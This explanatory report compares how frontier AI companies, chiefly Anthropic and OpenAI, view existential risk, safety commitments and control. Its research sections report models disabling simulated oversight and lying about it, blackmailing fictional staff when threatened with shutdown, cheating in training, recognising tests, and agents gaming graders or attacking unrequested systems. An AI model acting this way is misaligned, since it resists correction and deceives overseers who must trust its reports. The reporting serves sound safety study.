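# How leading AI companies differ on existential risk and safety priorities

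## What AI companies mean by existential risk, and where they state it

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. One example would be a pandemic, engineered with AI's help, that killed everyone. Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and other founders of computing worried that machines might escape human control, and AI companies now address this worry in their policies. Leaders of several frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, have publicly said that their own work could lead to extinction. Other leaders dismiss the idea, and those who take it seriously disagree about which dangers to prioritize and what developers should do about them.

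### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most cognitive work. A single AGI system could keep a firm's accounts, draft its contracts and write its software about as well as ordinary staff. Companies define AGI differently. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind paper (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), defines it as AI that performs at the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. The paper adds that the first such system will be superhuman at many tasks, because present models already are.

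Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best human experts in nearly every field, such as a system that could do in one year what would take an entire scientific discipline ten. Genewein and colleagues use a similar threshold, a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend a decade on a single problem. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), written for the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, uses a lower threshold, AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. A company that promises superintelligence and a campaigner who wants to ban it may therefore be referring to different systems.

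Recursive self-improvement is AI doing the research that produces more capable AI, which then does the same. For instance, a model might write training data for a better model, which writes better data still. Genewein and colleagues think this loop is plausibly running already. It matters because it could make AI progress accelerate. They estimate that effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for how efficiently algorithms use it, grows about tenfold a year, the product of a 1.5-fold improvement in hardware, 2.5-fold growth in investment and a 3-fold improvement in algorithms. If AI speeds up the research behind those gains, the growth rate itself can rise, and each doubling could come sooner than the last. Genewein and colleagues do not predict that this will happen. Growth in finite systems usually meets friction and flattens out, and nobody knows at what point that would happen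 in AI research.

Misuse is people using AI to do serious harm, as when a novice makes a biological weapon with a chatbot's guidance. Misalignment is an AI system pursuing aims its developers did not intend. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a small case in which an agent learned to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or shut down an AI system, for example because it has copied itself onto servers its developer cannot reach. Misalignment can lead to loss of control, though a person could also instruct a system to escape.

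A company that fears misuse most will focus on who can use its models and for what, but those precautions do little against a model whose own aims are wrong.

### Why control might fail

The case for worry starts with the fact that developers train a model on examples and feedback instead of writing out its rules, so they cannot fully predict or control how it will behave. The feedback can also reward the wrong thing. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which feedback on a model's answers made it better at convincing human evaluators that it was right, but did not make it right more often.

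Suppose a much more capable model acquires a slightly wrong aim in this way. Correction or shutdown would keep it from achieving that aim, so resisting them would serve the aim, whatever it was, and so would behaving well while the developers were watching. Tests would then be falsely reassuring, and models already regularly identify test prompts as tests. If a company under commercial pressure also connects the model to important computer systems, with permission to run code or spend money, the model would have the means to stop people from taking back control.

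Laboratory results support parts of this chain. When researchers told models to reach a goal "at all costs", the models switched off simulated oversight and then gave false accounts of what they had done. Because the instruction encouraged ruthlessness and the oversight wasn't real, the result shows that models can act this way under pressure, but not how often they would do so without such an instruction.

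In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that no system yet combined the necessary abilities. Agents lost track of long tasks and could not reliably copy themselves to new machines. Such judgements date quickly, because the length of task that agents could handle had doubled every seven months on average since 2019. Anthropic's Mythos model has since found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities and written working attacks on them without human guidance, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Bengio and colleagues think skill at cyberattack is one of the abilities that could help a system resist attempts to regain control.

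Sceptics mostly argue that AI will never gain the skills to defeat human oversight, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor regard AI as a "normal technology" whose effects would be profound, but no larger than those of the internet, and slow enough for societies to adapt. Genewein and colleagues treat this view as the main alternative to radical change. Bengio and colleagues find the evidence too thin to determine whether today's failures would grow into loss of control, so well-informed companies can disagree.

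### The companies

Ten developers figure most in the dispute:

- Anthropic, the maker of Claude, is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. It raised a record $81.3 billion when it went public in November 2026, as CBS News reported in *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history* (2026).
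- OpenAI makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it.
- Google DeepMind is Google's AI laboratory and develops Gemini.
- Meta, the owner of Facebook, builds its Muse models in a division named Meta Superintelligence Labs.
- xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the maker of Grok, now belongs to his rocket company SpaceX.
- Microsoft could not pursue AGI under an earlier contract with OpenAI, and began its own "humanist superintelligence" effort in November 2025, as Axios reported in *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025).
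- DeepSeek is a Chinese developer whose chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, rarely speaks in public.
- Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, is a Chinese developer that makes the GLM models.
- Alibaba, the Chinese technology group, develops the Qwen models through its cloud business.
- Mistral, a French company, is the leading European developer.

### Four kinds of evidence

Outsiders can't directly observe how much a company's leaders care about a danger, so they infer it from the leaders' statements and the company's governance, actions and published research.

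Statements such as charters, essays, interviews and testimony show which dangers a company's leaders say they believe in, and outsiders can use them to hold the company to account. But statements are easy to make, and they vary with the speaker. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has argued that the world should take AI's risks as seriously as climate change, but Sundar Pichai, who runs Google, told a summit in 2025 that "the biggest risk could be missing out". Silence is even harder to interpret. DeepSeek's leaders do not discuss extreme risks, but Beijing reportedly instructed the company not to speak to the media without approval.

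Published research shows what a company's scientists understand about a danger and where some of its money goes. But a company that publishes a paper on detecting deception in models may not apply the method to the models it sells, and it can withhold unwelcome results.

Governance covers a company's legal form, board, internal safety rules and whistleblower protections. These show who has the formal power to stop a release, but whether those people would stop a profitable one becomes clear only when the case arises. A company can also often rewrite its own rules.

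Conduct means what a company tests, releases, sells and lobbies for. It is the hardest of the four to fake because acting on a concern usually costs money, but a company's motives can still be unclear. Anthropic gave up a Pentagon contract because it would not allow unrestricted military use of its model. Its stated concerns were autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, so the refusal is little evidence of how it would act on a risk of extinction.

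The Future of Life Institute, whose index grades all of these companies except Microsoft, could not independently verify their claims and had to assume official reports were truthful. Five of the nine companies answered its survey. The institute also takes a side in the debate. It organised the October 2025 call to ban superintelligence and counts endorsement of that call among its indicators.

### Three texts in common

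Company statements are hard to compare because each company chooses its own words. On three occasions, however, many developers or their leaders could choose whether to sign the same text.

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, released its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* on 30 May 2023. The signatories agree that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all signed, as did Microsoft's chief technology officer and chief scientific officer. No leader from Meta had signed by the time the statement was released, according to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

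The sentence contains no measures or deadlines and does not limit what its signatories may build. They signed as individuals, and some have since changed jobs. Mustafa Suleyman signed as head of the start-up Inflection AI and now runs Microsoft's AI division. Anca Dragan signed as a Berkeley professor and now leads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind.

AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. According to AGORA's archived copy, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company voluntarily agrees to publish a safety framework, which is a policy on testing its models for severe dangers and responding to what it finds. The framework must set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable unless the company reduced it. In the extreme case, the companies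 promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep risks below the thresholds.

That promise makes no exception for what competitors do. How much it restricts a company depends on the thresholds, which each company sets for itself with outside advice. Each company also assesses for itself whether the remaining risk falls below its thresholds, and it may later change its approach if it explains the change publicly.

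The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* records that sixteen companies signed at the start, including eight on the list above (all but DeepSeek and Alibaba). MLex (2025) reported four more signatories in February 2025, including the chipmaker Nvidia. The commitments concern "severe risks", so Meta and Mistral could join without endorsing the claim about extinction. The companies were to publish their frameworks by a summit in France in February 2025, but *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted only twelve that had done so by December of that year. In mid-2026 the Future of Life Institute still found no framework from Mistral or Z.ai.

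The October 2025 statement on superintelligence would restrict developers far more. Its signatories want a ban on building superintelligence, to last until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports the project. More than 50,000 people signed it, according to the Center for AI Safety, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Peng Zhang, the chief executive of Z.ai, also signed. The organisers published comments from Altman, Amodei, Suleyman and Musk beside the statement, but Gizmodo pointed out that none of the four had signed it.

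| Company | Extinction statement, 2023 | Seoul commitments, 2024 | Superintelligence statement, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei and other leaders | Signed | Six staff, no leaders |
| OpenAI | Sam Altman and other leaders | Signed | Four staff, no leaders |
| Google DeepMind | Demis Hassabis and other leaders | Signed, as Google | Five staff, no leaders |
| Meta | No leaders at release | Signed | None |
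| xAI | Two co-founders | Signed | None |
| Microsoft | Two senior executives | Signed | Suleyman did not sign |
| DeepSeek | None recorded | Not signed | None |
| Z.ai | None recorded | Signed, as Zhipu | Chief executive Peng Zhang |
| Alibaba | None recorded | Not signed | None |
| Mistral | None recorded | Signed | None |

A chief executive who did not sign may think the danger is exaggerated, or may accept it but believe that a ban would fail. Zhang's signature also needs careful interpretation, because his company has not yet published the framework it promised in Seoul.

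In July 2026, some of the same leaders made a milder request. Fortune (2026) reported that Amodei, Dragan and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta had signed "Pacing the Frontier", which asks for government help to build the tools to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary.

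## Anthropic's view: build at the frontier to make the whole industry safer

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warns that models like his company's could cause a catastrophe. He left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic partly because he thought OpenAI was neglecting safety, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI*. He gives three main reasons for building the technology anyway: powerful AI will arrive whether or not Anthropic makes it, the danger depends on how developers make it, and a careful company at the frontier can get others to meet its standards.

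### The premises

Amodei's January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* argues that powerful AI is inevitable. He wrote that the method for building it is so simple that if one company didn't, others would nearly as fast. If every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian states would carry on. He sees no way to persuade them to stop, because AI has enormous economic and military value and nobody could enforce an agreement. By "powerful AI" he means a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works alone for days or weeks, and can run as millions of copies. He thought it could be as little as one or two years away.

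Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that even if AI is inevitable, the chance of catastrophe is not fixed, and the right choices can make the risks very small. Whether a model helps someone build a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its developer installs and tests. The risk of losing control of it depends on how carefully the developer trains it, how well researchers can see what it is doing, and whether the company will hold it back when something looks wrong. Anthropic's whole strategy depends on this claim, because if no amount of care could make superintelligence safe, a careful company at the frontier would only bring disaster closer.

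The company also believes safety researchers need to work on the most capable models. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) explains that some of the worst problems may appear only in systems near human level, and that some safety methods work only on large models. If such models turn out to be very dangerous, researchers will probably need to study them to prove it.

### How the race to the top works

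Amodei calls the strategy a "race to the top", by which he means showing that responsible practices are possible, then letting competition for staff, customers and reputation spread them. The term does not refer to rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

Amodei's main example is hiring. Anthropic has recruited thousands of people, and many chose it for some responsible practice. When a candidate turns down a rival for such a reason, for example because Anthropic publishes more about its models' failures, Amodei asks them to tell the rival. He writes that after a few such refusals, the rival almost always becomes much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes put the same pressure on rivals. Published safety methods spread more directly, since any company can copy them, and Amodei says other developers have adopted parts of Anthropic's training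 method, Constitutional AI.

In the filmed interview *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), Amodei described a carrot and a stick for spreading practices across the AI industry. The carrot is inspiration, and he gave the example of Google DeepMind beginning research similar to Anthropic's work on the inner workings of its models. The stick is embarrassment, because once most of the industry follows a practice, the remaining companies look bad without it and often adopt it grudgingly.

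The evidence for the hiring effect is Amodei's own testimony. He names neither the practices nor the rivals, and a company that becomes interested in a practice may never adopt it. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) likes the mechanism but suspects that it can mislead rivals, because candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may cite whatever Anthropic values. Rivals would then overestimate how much it matters to recruits.

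Amodei concedes that while the race to the top works best for the leading company, "being ahead also accelerates the field". He adds that a company in second place can still push others to improve, though less powerfully.

### The dangers, and the odds

*The Adolescence of Technology* covers five dangers:

- AI systems could turn against people and take control of the world.
- Terrorists or other malicious people could use AI to cause mass destruction.
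- A dictator or a rogue company could use AI to seize power over everyone else.
- AI could cause mass unemployment and concentrate wealth in very few hands.
- Rapid change could have indirect effects that nobody foresees, such as widespread addiction to AI.

Biology worries Amodei by far the most among the forms of destructive misuse, though he does not rank the five risks overall. At present, few people have both the skill to release a plague and the desire to kill at random, because those with the skill are mostly trained biologists with careers to lose. A model that walked malicious novices through every step would give them the skill they lack. He expects that if enough such people could easily kill millions, one of them eventually would.

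He takes a middle position on misalignment. Models have already deceived, cheated and blackmailed in tests, so he rejects the view that they will simply do as their developers ask. He also rejects the argument that training must produce systems that seek power. That argument depends on a model having a single fixed goal, whereas Anthropic's researchers find that models absorb many humanlike personalities from the text they learn from. His own, less specific concern is that intelligence, independent action, persistence and poor controllability are together "a recipe for existential danger". For example, a model might pick up the idea of rebellion from science fiction, or take a moral idea to an extreme and conclude that humanity deserves extermination for eating animals.

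By September his tone had become more urgent. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, again listed loss of control, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and economic disruption, then described two developments that had changed his mind about speed. The first was that the beginnings of recursive self-improvement had made AI advance drastically faster since roughly the summer. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading them. The incident hurt no one and did little damage, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, equally misaligned, could take over the internet through a network of hijacked machines.

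Amodei's best-known estimate dates from 17 September 2025, when an interviewer asked for his "p(doom)", shorthand for the probability that AI destroys humanity. He said he hated the term, then gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well" (Axios, *Amodei on AI*, 2025). "Really, really badly" could include outcomes well short of extinction. In *Here's how AI could kill us all*, Scribner (2026) gives Amodei's range as 10% to 25% for a catastrophic outcome, and notes that there is no scientific way to determine such odds. Amodei's estimate is consistent with his belief that good choices would make the risks very small only if he sees a real chance that companies and governments will choose badly.

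Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10% and said that the company still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Fortune reported in October 2026 that Anthropic also listed the end of humanity among the risk factors for investors in its stock-market filing.

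### Why Amodei rejects a pause

In his November essay, Amodei calls a halt "both infeasible and undesirable". He believes that a halt might let authoritarian states build powerful AI first, that the world would lose great benefits, and that developers can build AI safely.

When campaigners proposed a pause in 2023, he objected that nobody would have known what to do with the time. The models of that period could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone in a significant way, so studying them to understand the dangers of later systems would have been like studying bacteria to understand human psychology. He thinks today's models are far more informative. He believes researchers could greatly reduce the risk if slowing down gave them even a year or two before models reach critical abilities, and they used that time well.

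His position changed substantially within a year. In January 2026 he called stopping "or even substantially slowing" the technology "fundamentally untenable". At most, he thought democracies could slow down slightly if they denied chips to authoritarian rivals. By September he wrote that companies must slow down, and he proposed ways of pacing AI development together. Faster progress and the swarm incident changed his mind about slowing down, but he still opposes a full stop.

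He writes that if Anthropic ever came to believe that safe AI was impossible, "we would stop". In January he said that much stronger action, including by governments, would require better evidence of imminent, concrete danger and enough detail about it to write rules that might work. In the bleakest scenario in *Core views*, nobody can control a system more capable than people, and Anthropic's task would be to prove this and raise the alarm. In a slightly less bleak case, the world might halt AI progress while safety research caught up. The signs could be sudden and hard to spot, so Anthropic said it would assume that it might be in such a world until it had sufficient evidence otherwise.

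None of these statements specifies a test result that would make Anthropic stop. The company once promised to tie further development to its safety standards, but it has since changed that promise. A decision to stop could involve others besides Amodei, including the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to protect Anthropic's public mission.

### What the view means for research

If the danger depends on how developers build AI, they need ways to shape a model's behaviour and check the results. Anthropic's main tool for shaping behaviour is a constitution, a public document that sets out the values it wants Claude to have. Claude works with this text throughout the later stage of training, and Anthropic aims for a model that almost always follows it. The version published in January 2026 explains principles and the reasons for them, and contains few specific rules such as "don't help the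 user hotwire a car". It also encourages Claude to think of itself as an ethical and balanced person. Nobody can write a rule for every situation that millions of users will create, and Anthropic expects character to carry over to new situations better than a list of rules would.

One experiment shows why the company treats character as a technical matter. Researchers told Claude not to cheat, then trained it on tasks where cheating was possible. Claude cheated, and afterwards behaved destructively in other ways, as if it had taken on the role of a bad person. The researchers then asked Claude to cheat whenever it could, because this would help them understand the training tasks. According to Amodei, this solved the problem because cheating no longer conflicted with being good.

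Anthropic also tests for misalignment by putting models in invented situations. When researchers told Claude that it faced shutdown, it sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees in charge, and models from other major developers often did the same. Critics call such tests artificial. Amodei replies that real training may contain similar traps that developers will recognise only afterwards, and that the cheating experiment used real training tasks.

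Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised some of these situations as tests, which makes its good behaviour in them less reassuring. Anthropic therefore invests in interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. Its researchers have identified tens of millions of "features", patterns inside a model that correspond to ideas people can understand, and can change the model's behaviour by strengthening a feature. When they altered an experimental model so that it no longer recognised that it was being tested, it behaved worse. Anthropic now uses these methods to check new models for signs of deception before releasing them.

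A newer line of research uses AI to do the safety research. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested whether AI agents could find training methods that correct ten known faults, including deception, flattery and giving in to users who try to bypass a model's safeguards. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research and the other agents' results, proposed a method and wrote the code. A monitoring model checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as copying answers from a stronger model. The agent then trained a small open model for about 30 minutes, and a separate program scored it.

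The score measured how much of the gap to perfect behaviour the training had closed, or (new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score). A model that went from 60% to 80% honest answers would have closed half the gap. The program combined several tests of the same fault by multiplying their results and taking a root, so a method that failed to improve one test scored zero overall. This kept agents from succeeding by improving only one easy test. The program also disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

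For all ten faults, the agents' best method improved on the untrained model in a test the agents had never seen. The gains also held on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers submitted their ideas without testing or revising them, while each winning agent method was the best of about 150 attempts and its score was partly due to luck. They also caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method to try for a luckier score.

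In a smaller trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on a partly trained version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65% on a behavioural audit covering the ten faults, compared with 72% for the released model. This trial is closer to the situation that matters, in which an existing model helps align its successor.

Researchers already know how to measure all these faults. But Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that much alignment research consists of vaguer tasks that people struggle to check. Without trying to deceive anyone, AI agents could produce a convincing but mistaken case that a new model is safe, and the developer would release the model with false confidence. Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not extend to these vaguer tasks. They also warn that alignment may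 improve more slowly than capability, because feedback on capability is easier to get.

The study supports only part of Anthropic's case for being at the frontier. The agents ran on a commercial model at about $4 an hour and trained small open models, so a university could have done most of the work. The exception was the trial on the unfinished Claude, which required access that only a frontier developer could give. Safety researchers may well need frontier models without needing to work for a company that builds them.

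### Does Anthropic speed up the race it fears?

In 2023 Anthropic worried publicly about accelerating the field. It said it generally did not publish research on making models more capable, and had held back the first Claude until the gap with the best public models had narrowed. By June 2026 Amodei was describing the company as "very far ahead right now on model quality". *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses Anthropic's leaders of giving early investors and staff the impression that the company would not push the frontier, then pushing it without acknowledging a change of policy. Such private impressions are hard to verify, and *Core views* did say that safety research had to happen at the frontier, but the company has gone from waiting for others to release first to leading.

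Commercial incentives make such a change unsurprising. In *Anthropic*, his notes on *Core views*, Andy Matuschak objects that founders, funders and staff would all face enormous incentives to accelerate, and that Anthropic never explained how it would resist them. He also asks why other laboratories would pay attention to its safety work. The race to the top is an answer to that question. The incentives have grown since he wrote, now that Anthropic has public shareholders, and Amodei has admitted that the company struggles to balance safety with commercial pressure.

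Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic pushes others to compete by trying to build superintelligence itself, and that the safety standards it spreads are still "woefully inadequate". If he is right about the standards, they don't justify the added competition, particularly since Amodei accepts that a company can raise standards from second place.

Even if powerful AI is inevitable, Anthropic may not be making it safer. Every developer can say that its rivals would build powerful AI anyway, and each new competitor makes that truer for the rest. Competition could also make powerful AI arrive sooner, which matters a great deal if Amodei is right that a year or two of extra safety work would greatly reduce the risk. If Anthropic brought dangerous models forward by six months, the race to the top would have to prevent more harm than six more months of research could have. Nobody has measured either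 effect, so neither Anthropic nor its critics can show whether it has reduced or increased the overall risk.

Anthropic replies that staying behind would leave the frontier to less careful companies, and that it has made sacrifices for the sake of caution. Amodei says the company delayed releasing its Mythos model because the model could enable cyberattacks, and gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off access in China. The Mythos delay is better evidence of caution, because the withdrawal from China also served his aim of keeping democracies ahead. Mowshowitz judges that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests and sometimes does not. Amodei also denies that his warnings serve to protect the company from competition. *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (Ma, 2026) reports his answer that Anthropic has supported policies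 that would slow frontier companies and favour smaller rivals.

Some of the sharpest criticism has come from inside Anthropic. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had moved there from OpenAI, resigned in September 2026 and accused frontier companies of "gambling with our lives". The journalist Amrith Ramkumar explained in a PBS segment carried by TPT that Coxon had joined because of Anthropic's reputation for safety, but concluded within months that competition prevents any company from developing frontier AI safely. Both Coxon and Amodei want governments to step in. Amodei wrote in January that commercial pressure would make it ever harder for companies to concentrate on keeping AI under control, and that "the only solution is legislation". They disagree about whether a company should keep building the most powerful models until such laws exist.

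## OpenAI's view: keep people in control and spread the power widely

OpenAI agrees with Anthropic that a company has to build frontier models if it wants to influence how AI turns out. Anthropic's Amodei expects careful developers to raise one another's standards, while Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, relies more on wide access. He thinks that if nearly everyone can use powerful AI, no company or government can dominate the rest, and society can build up its defences as the technology improves. He also wants people to stay in control of AI, which can conflict with spreading access so widely.

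### From the Charter to *An Alien Mind*

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI said its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. The company promised not to enable uses of AI that harm humanity or unduly concentrate power. It also argued that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI, because policy work and safety advocacy alone would not give it enough influence.

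In the Charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with, and start helping, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI first. OpenAI made this promise because it feared that the last stage before AGI would become a race with no time for safety precautions. The details would be agreed case by case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the other project succeeding within two years. OpenAI judges for itself whether a rival is close enough and careful enough, and the promise does not apply if OpenAI thinks it will get there first.

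In May 2023 Altman and two other OpenAI co-founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, published *Governance of superintelligence*, about systems far more capable than AGI. They cited the possibility of existential risk and proposed that the leading developers coordinate, perhaps by agreeing how much AI capability could grow each year. An international authority, similar to the one that inspects nuclear programmes, would audit every project above a certain size. They thought that stopping superintelligence altogether would take something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might fail.

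By 2026 OpenAI's leaders were writing much more about who would hold power. In *Our principles* (April 2026), Altman wrote that a handful of companies could control superintelligence or people could hold its power in a decentralised way, and he thought the second future much better. His five principles are democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. Resilience here means society's ability to withstand and recover from the disruptions AI causes.

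*Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, June 2026) set three goals for OpenAI: an automated AI researcher, faster economic growth, and a "personal AGI" for everyone on Earth. By September, Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, was much more alarmed. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), he wrote that he feared nobody was prepared for machine intelligence to keep rising rapidly. He believed that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up at full speed for much longer.

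Since 2018, OpenAI has kept the same mission and continued to insist on being at the frontier. Its leaders still want an international body, and in June 2026 they wrote that such a body should be able to slow AI development.

However, *Our principles* omits the promise to help a rival. Altman wrote instead that OpenAI expects periods when it must work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems before going further. The Charter was still on OpenAI's website that June, so the promise may stand. Altman did not explain the omission, although he promised in the same text to be transparent about when and why the company's principles change.

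OpenAI has also become less open. In its first tax filings, which Fortune (2026) reviewed, the company said it wanted to share its plans and capabilities openly, free of any need to make money. By 2018 it expected to publish less because of safety and security concerns. It now promises wide distribution in the form of access to its products.

### Two fears

Pachocki fears losing control of AI because researchers understand so little about the systems they build. He compares studying them to neuroscience, in that researchers can explain small mechanisms but not the whole system. An AI system can become dangerous once it surpasses people at enough things, even if it does not match them at everything. As it surpasses people at more things, its developers find it harder to tell how capable it is.

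Pachocki also expects the boundary between misuse and misalignment to blur. If a criminal trains a very capable agent to do harm, the agent may go well beyond what the criminal intended. He warns that some agents will pursue their own objectives and will bargain with, trick or blackmail people to get their help.

OpenAI's leaders have usually described AI as something that people direct. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Mowshowitz called this his central disagreement with the company, because he could not see how AI would remain a "mere tool" indefinitely. In a change of emphasis, Pachocki now warns against taking human control for granted, though he still hopes to preserve it.

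By November OpenAI's leaders no longer thought alignment alone would be enough. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes their warning that humans might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond their understanding. They therefore proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability.

The second fear is that a few people will hold all the power. Large undertakings have always needed the cooperation of many people, who could refuse. Pachocki expects a few people with a large computer to be able to do work that once took thousands of experts. A government or company with such a computer would depend much less on other people's consent.

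### The case for gradual, wide release

OpenAI calls its approach "iterative deployment", which means releasing each generation of models, learning from how people use it, and applying the lessons to the next. Altman traces the approach to GPT-2, an early language model that the company was nervous about releasing. He now thinks the worry was misplaced, but says it led OpenAI to one of its most important strategies.

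OpenAI argues that real users find faults and harmful uses that laboratory tests would miss. It also argues that institutions need time to adapt, and that they adapt better to a technology they can see. Altman and Pachocki compare AI with the car, which became broadly beneficial only after societies added seat belts, driving licences and crash tests.

The third part is that defenders need good models too. If AI makes it easier to break into computer systems, the people who maintain hospital software or power grids can use the same models to find and fix weaknesses first. Altman admits that access alone won't stop an engineered pathogen, so he also wants defences that work against any pathogen. OpenAI plans to support such work partly with money from its non-profit foundation.

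The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned of extinction from AI, rejects this reasoning for the most dangerous systems. Its *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* argues that if superintelligence has a decent chance of killing everyone, developers should wait until they know how to build it safely. Society could add seat belts after the first car crashes because people were still around to learn from them, which would not be true after an extinction.

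In *Hello World*, the first post on its alignment research blog, OpenAI wrote that nobody should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to "robustly align and control them". OpenAI and MIRI therefore disagree about whether experience with weaker models will show developers how to do that. Pachocki's own account gives some support to MIRI, since he says the field has no satisfactory theory of how a model's behaviour carries over to new situations. If he is right, a model's good record would be weak evidence of how a much more capable successor would behave.

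In 2025 Miles Brundage, who used to lead OpenAI's policy research, accused the company of rewriting the history of its approach to safety. He thought its new account favoured releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). Altman's later principles are closer to what Brundage wanted, since they include being cautious under uncertainty and relaxing restrictions as evidence accumulates. Altman doesn't say how much evidence is enough.

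### Where the two fears conflict

A model that can help millions of people design medicines may also help a few of them design a pathogen. Giving everyone full access increases the risk of catastrophe, but reserving the most dangerous abilities for trusted users concentrates power, because OpenAI decides who gets them. Altman concedes that OpenAI may at times have to "trade off some empowerment for more resilience".

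Competition creates a similar problem. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026), Altman and Brockman wrote that competition gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. But the Charter warns that competition could leave no time for safety. Its remedy, joining forces with the leading project, would give that project more power. An international authority strong enough to slow every developer would also concentrate power, though the public may find it easier to hold a government body to account than a company.

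Access also gives people only limited power. Someone with a personal AGI could start a business or contest a medical bill, but OpenAI would still own the model, decide what it won't do and could withdraw it. Altman recognises part of this problem and says that democratic processes, not only AI laboratories, should settle the key decisions about AI. OpenAI's leaders made the same point in 2023 and admitted that they did not yet know how to design such a process.

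### The Superalignment team

OpenAI's best-known attempt to solve the control problem began in July 2023. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI warned that superintelligence could lead to human extinction and said the company had no way to control such a system. Existing training methods rely on people to judge a model's work, and people won't be able to judge the work of much smarter systems. A new team under Sutskever, then chief scientist, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment, aimed to solve the core technical problem within four years. Leike gave the deadline as mid-2027 in AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023).

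The team planned to build an AI researcher about as capable as a human one, then use vast computing power to have it work on aligning its successors. To make sure this first researcher was trustworthy, the team would use AI to help people evaluate other AI, and would search automatically for bad behaviour. It would also deliberately train some misaligned models to see whether its methods caught them.

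OpenAI promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, spread over four years. The promise was vague. It set no yearly amounts, so most of the computing power could have come in the fourth year. It also covered all work on aligning superintelligence, and OpenAI expected many teams to contribute, so the company could have counted work done by other teams. As OpenAI bought more chips, the promised amount would become a smaller share of its total computing power.

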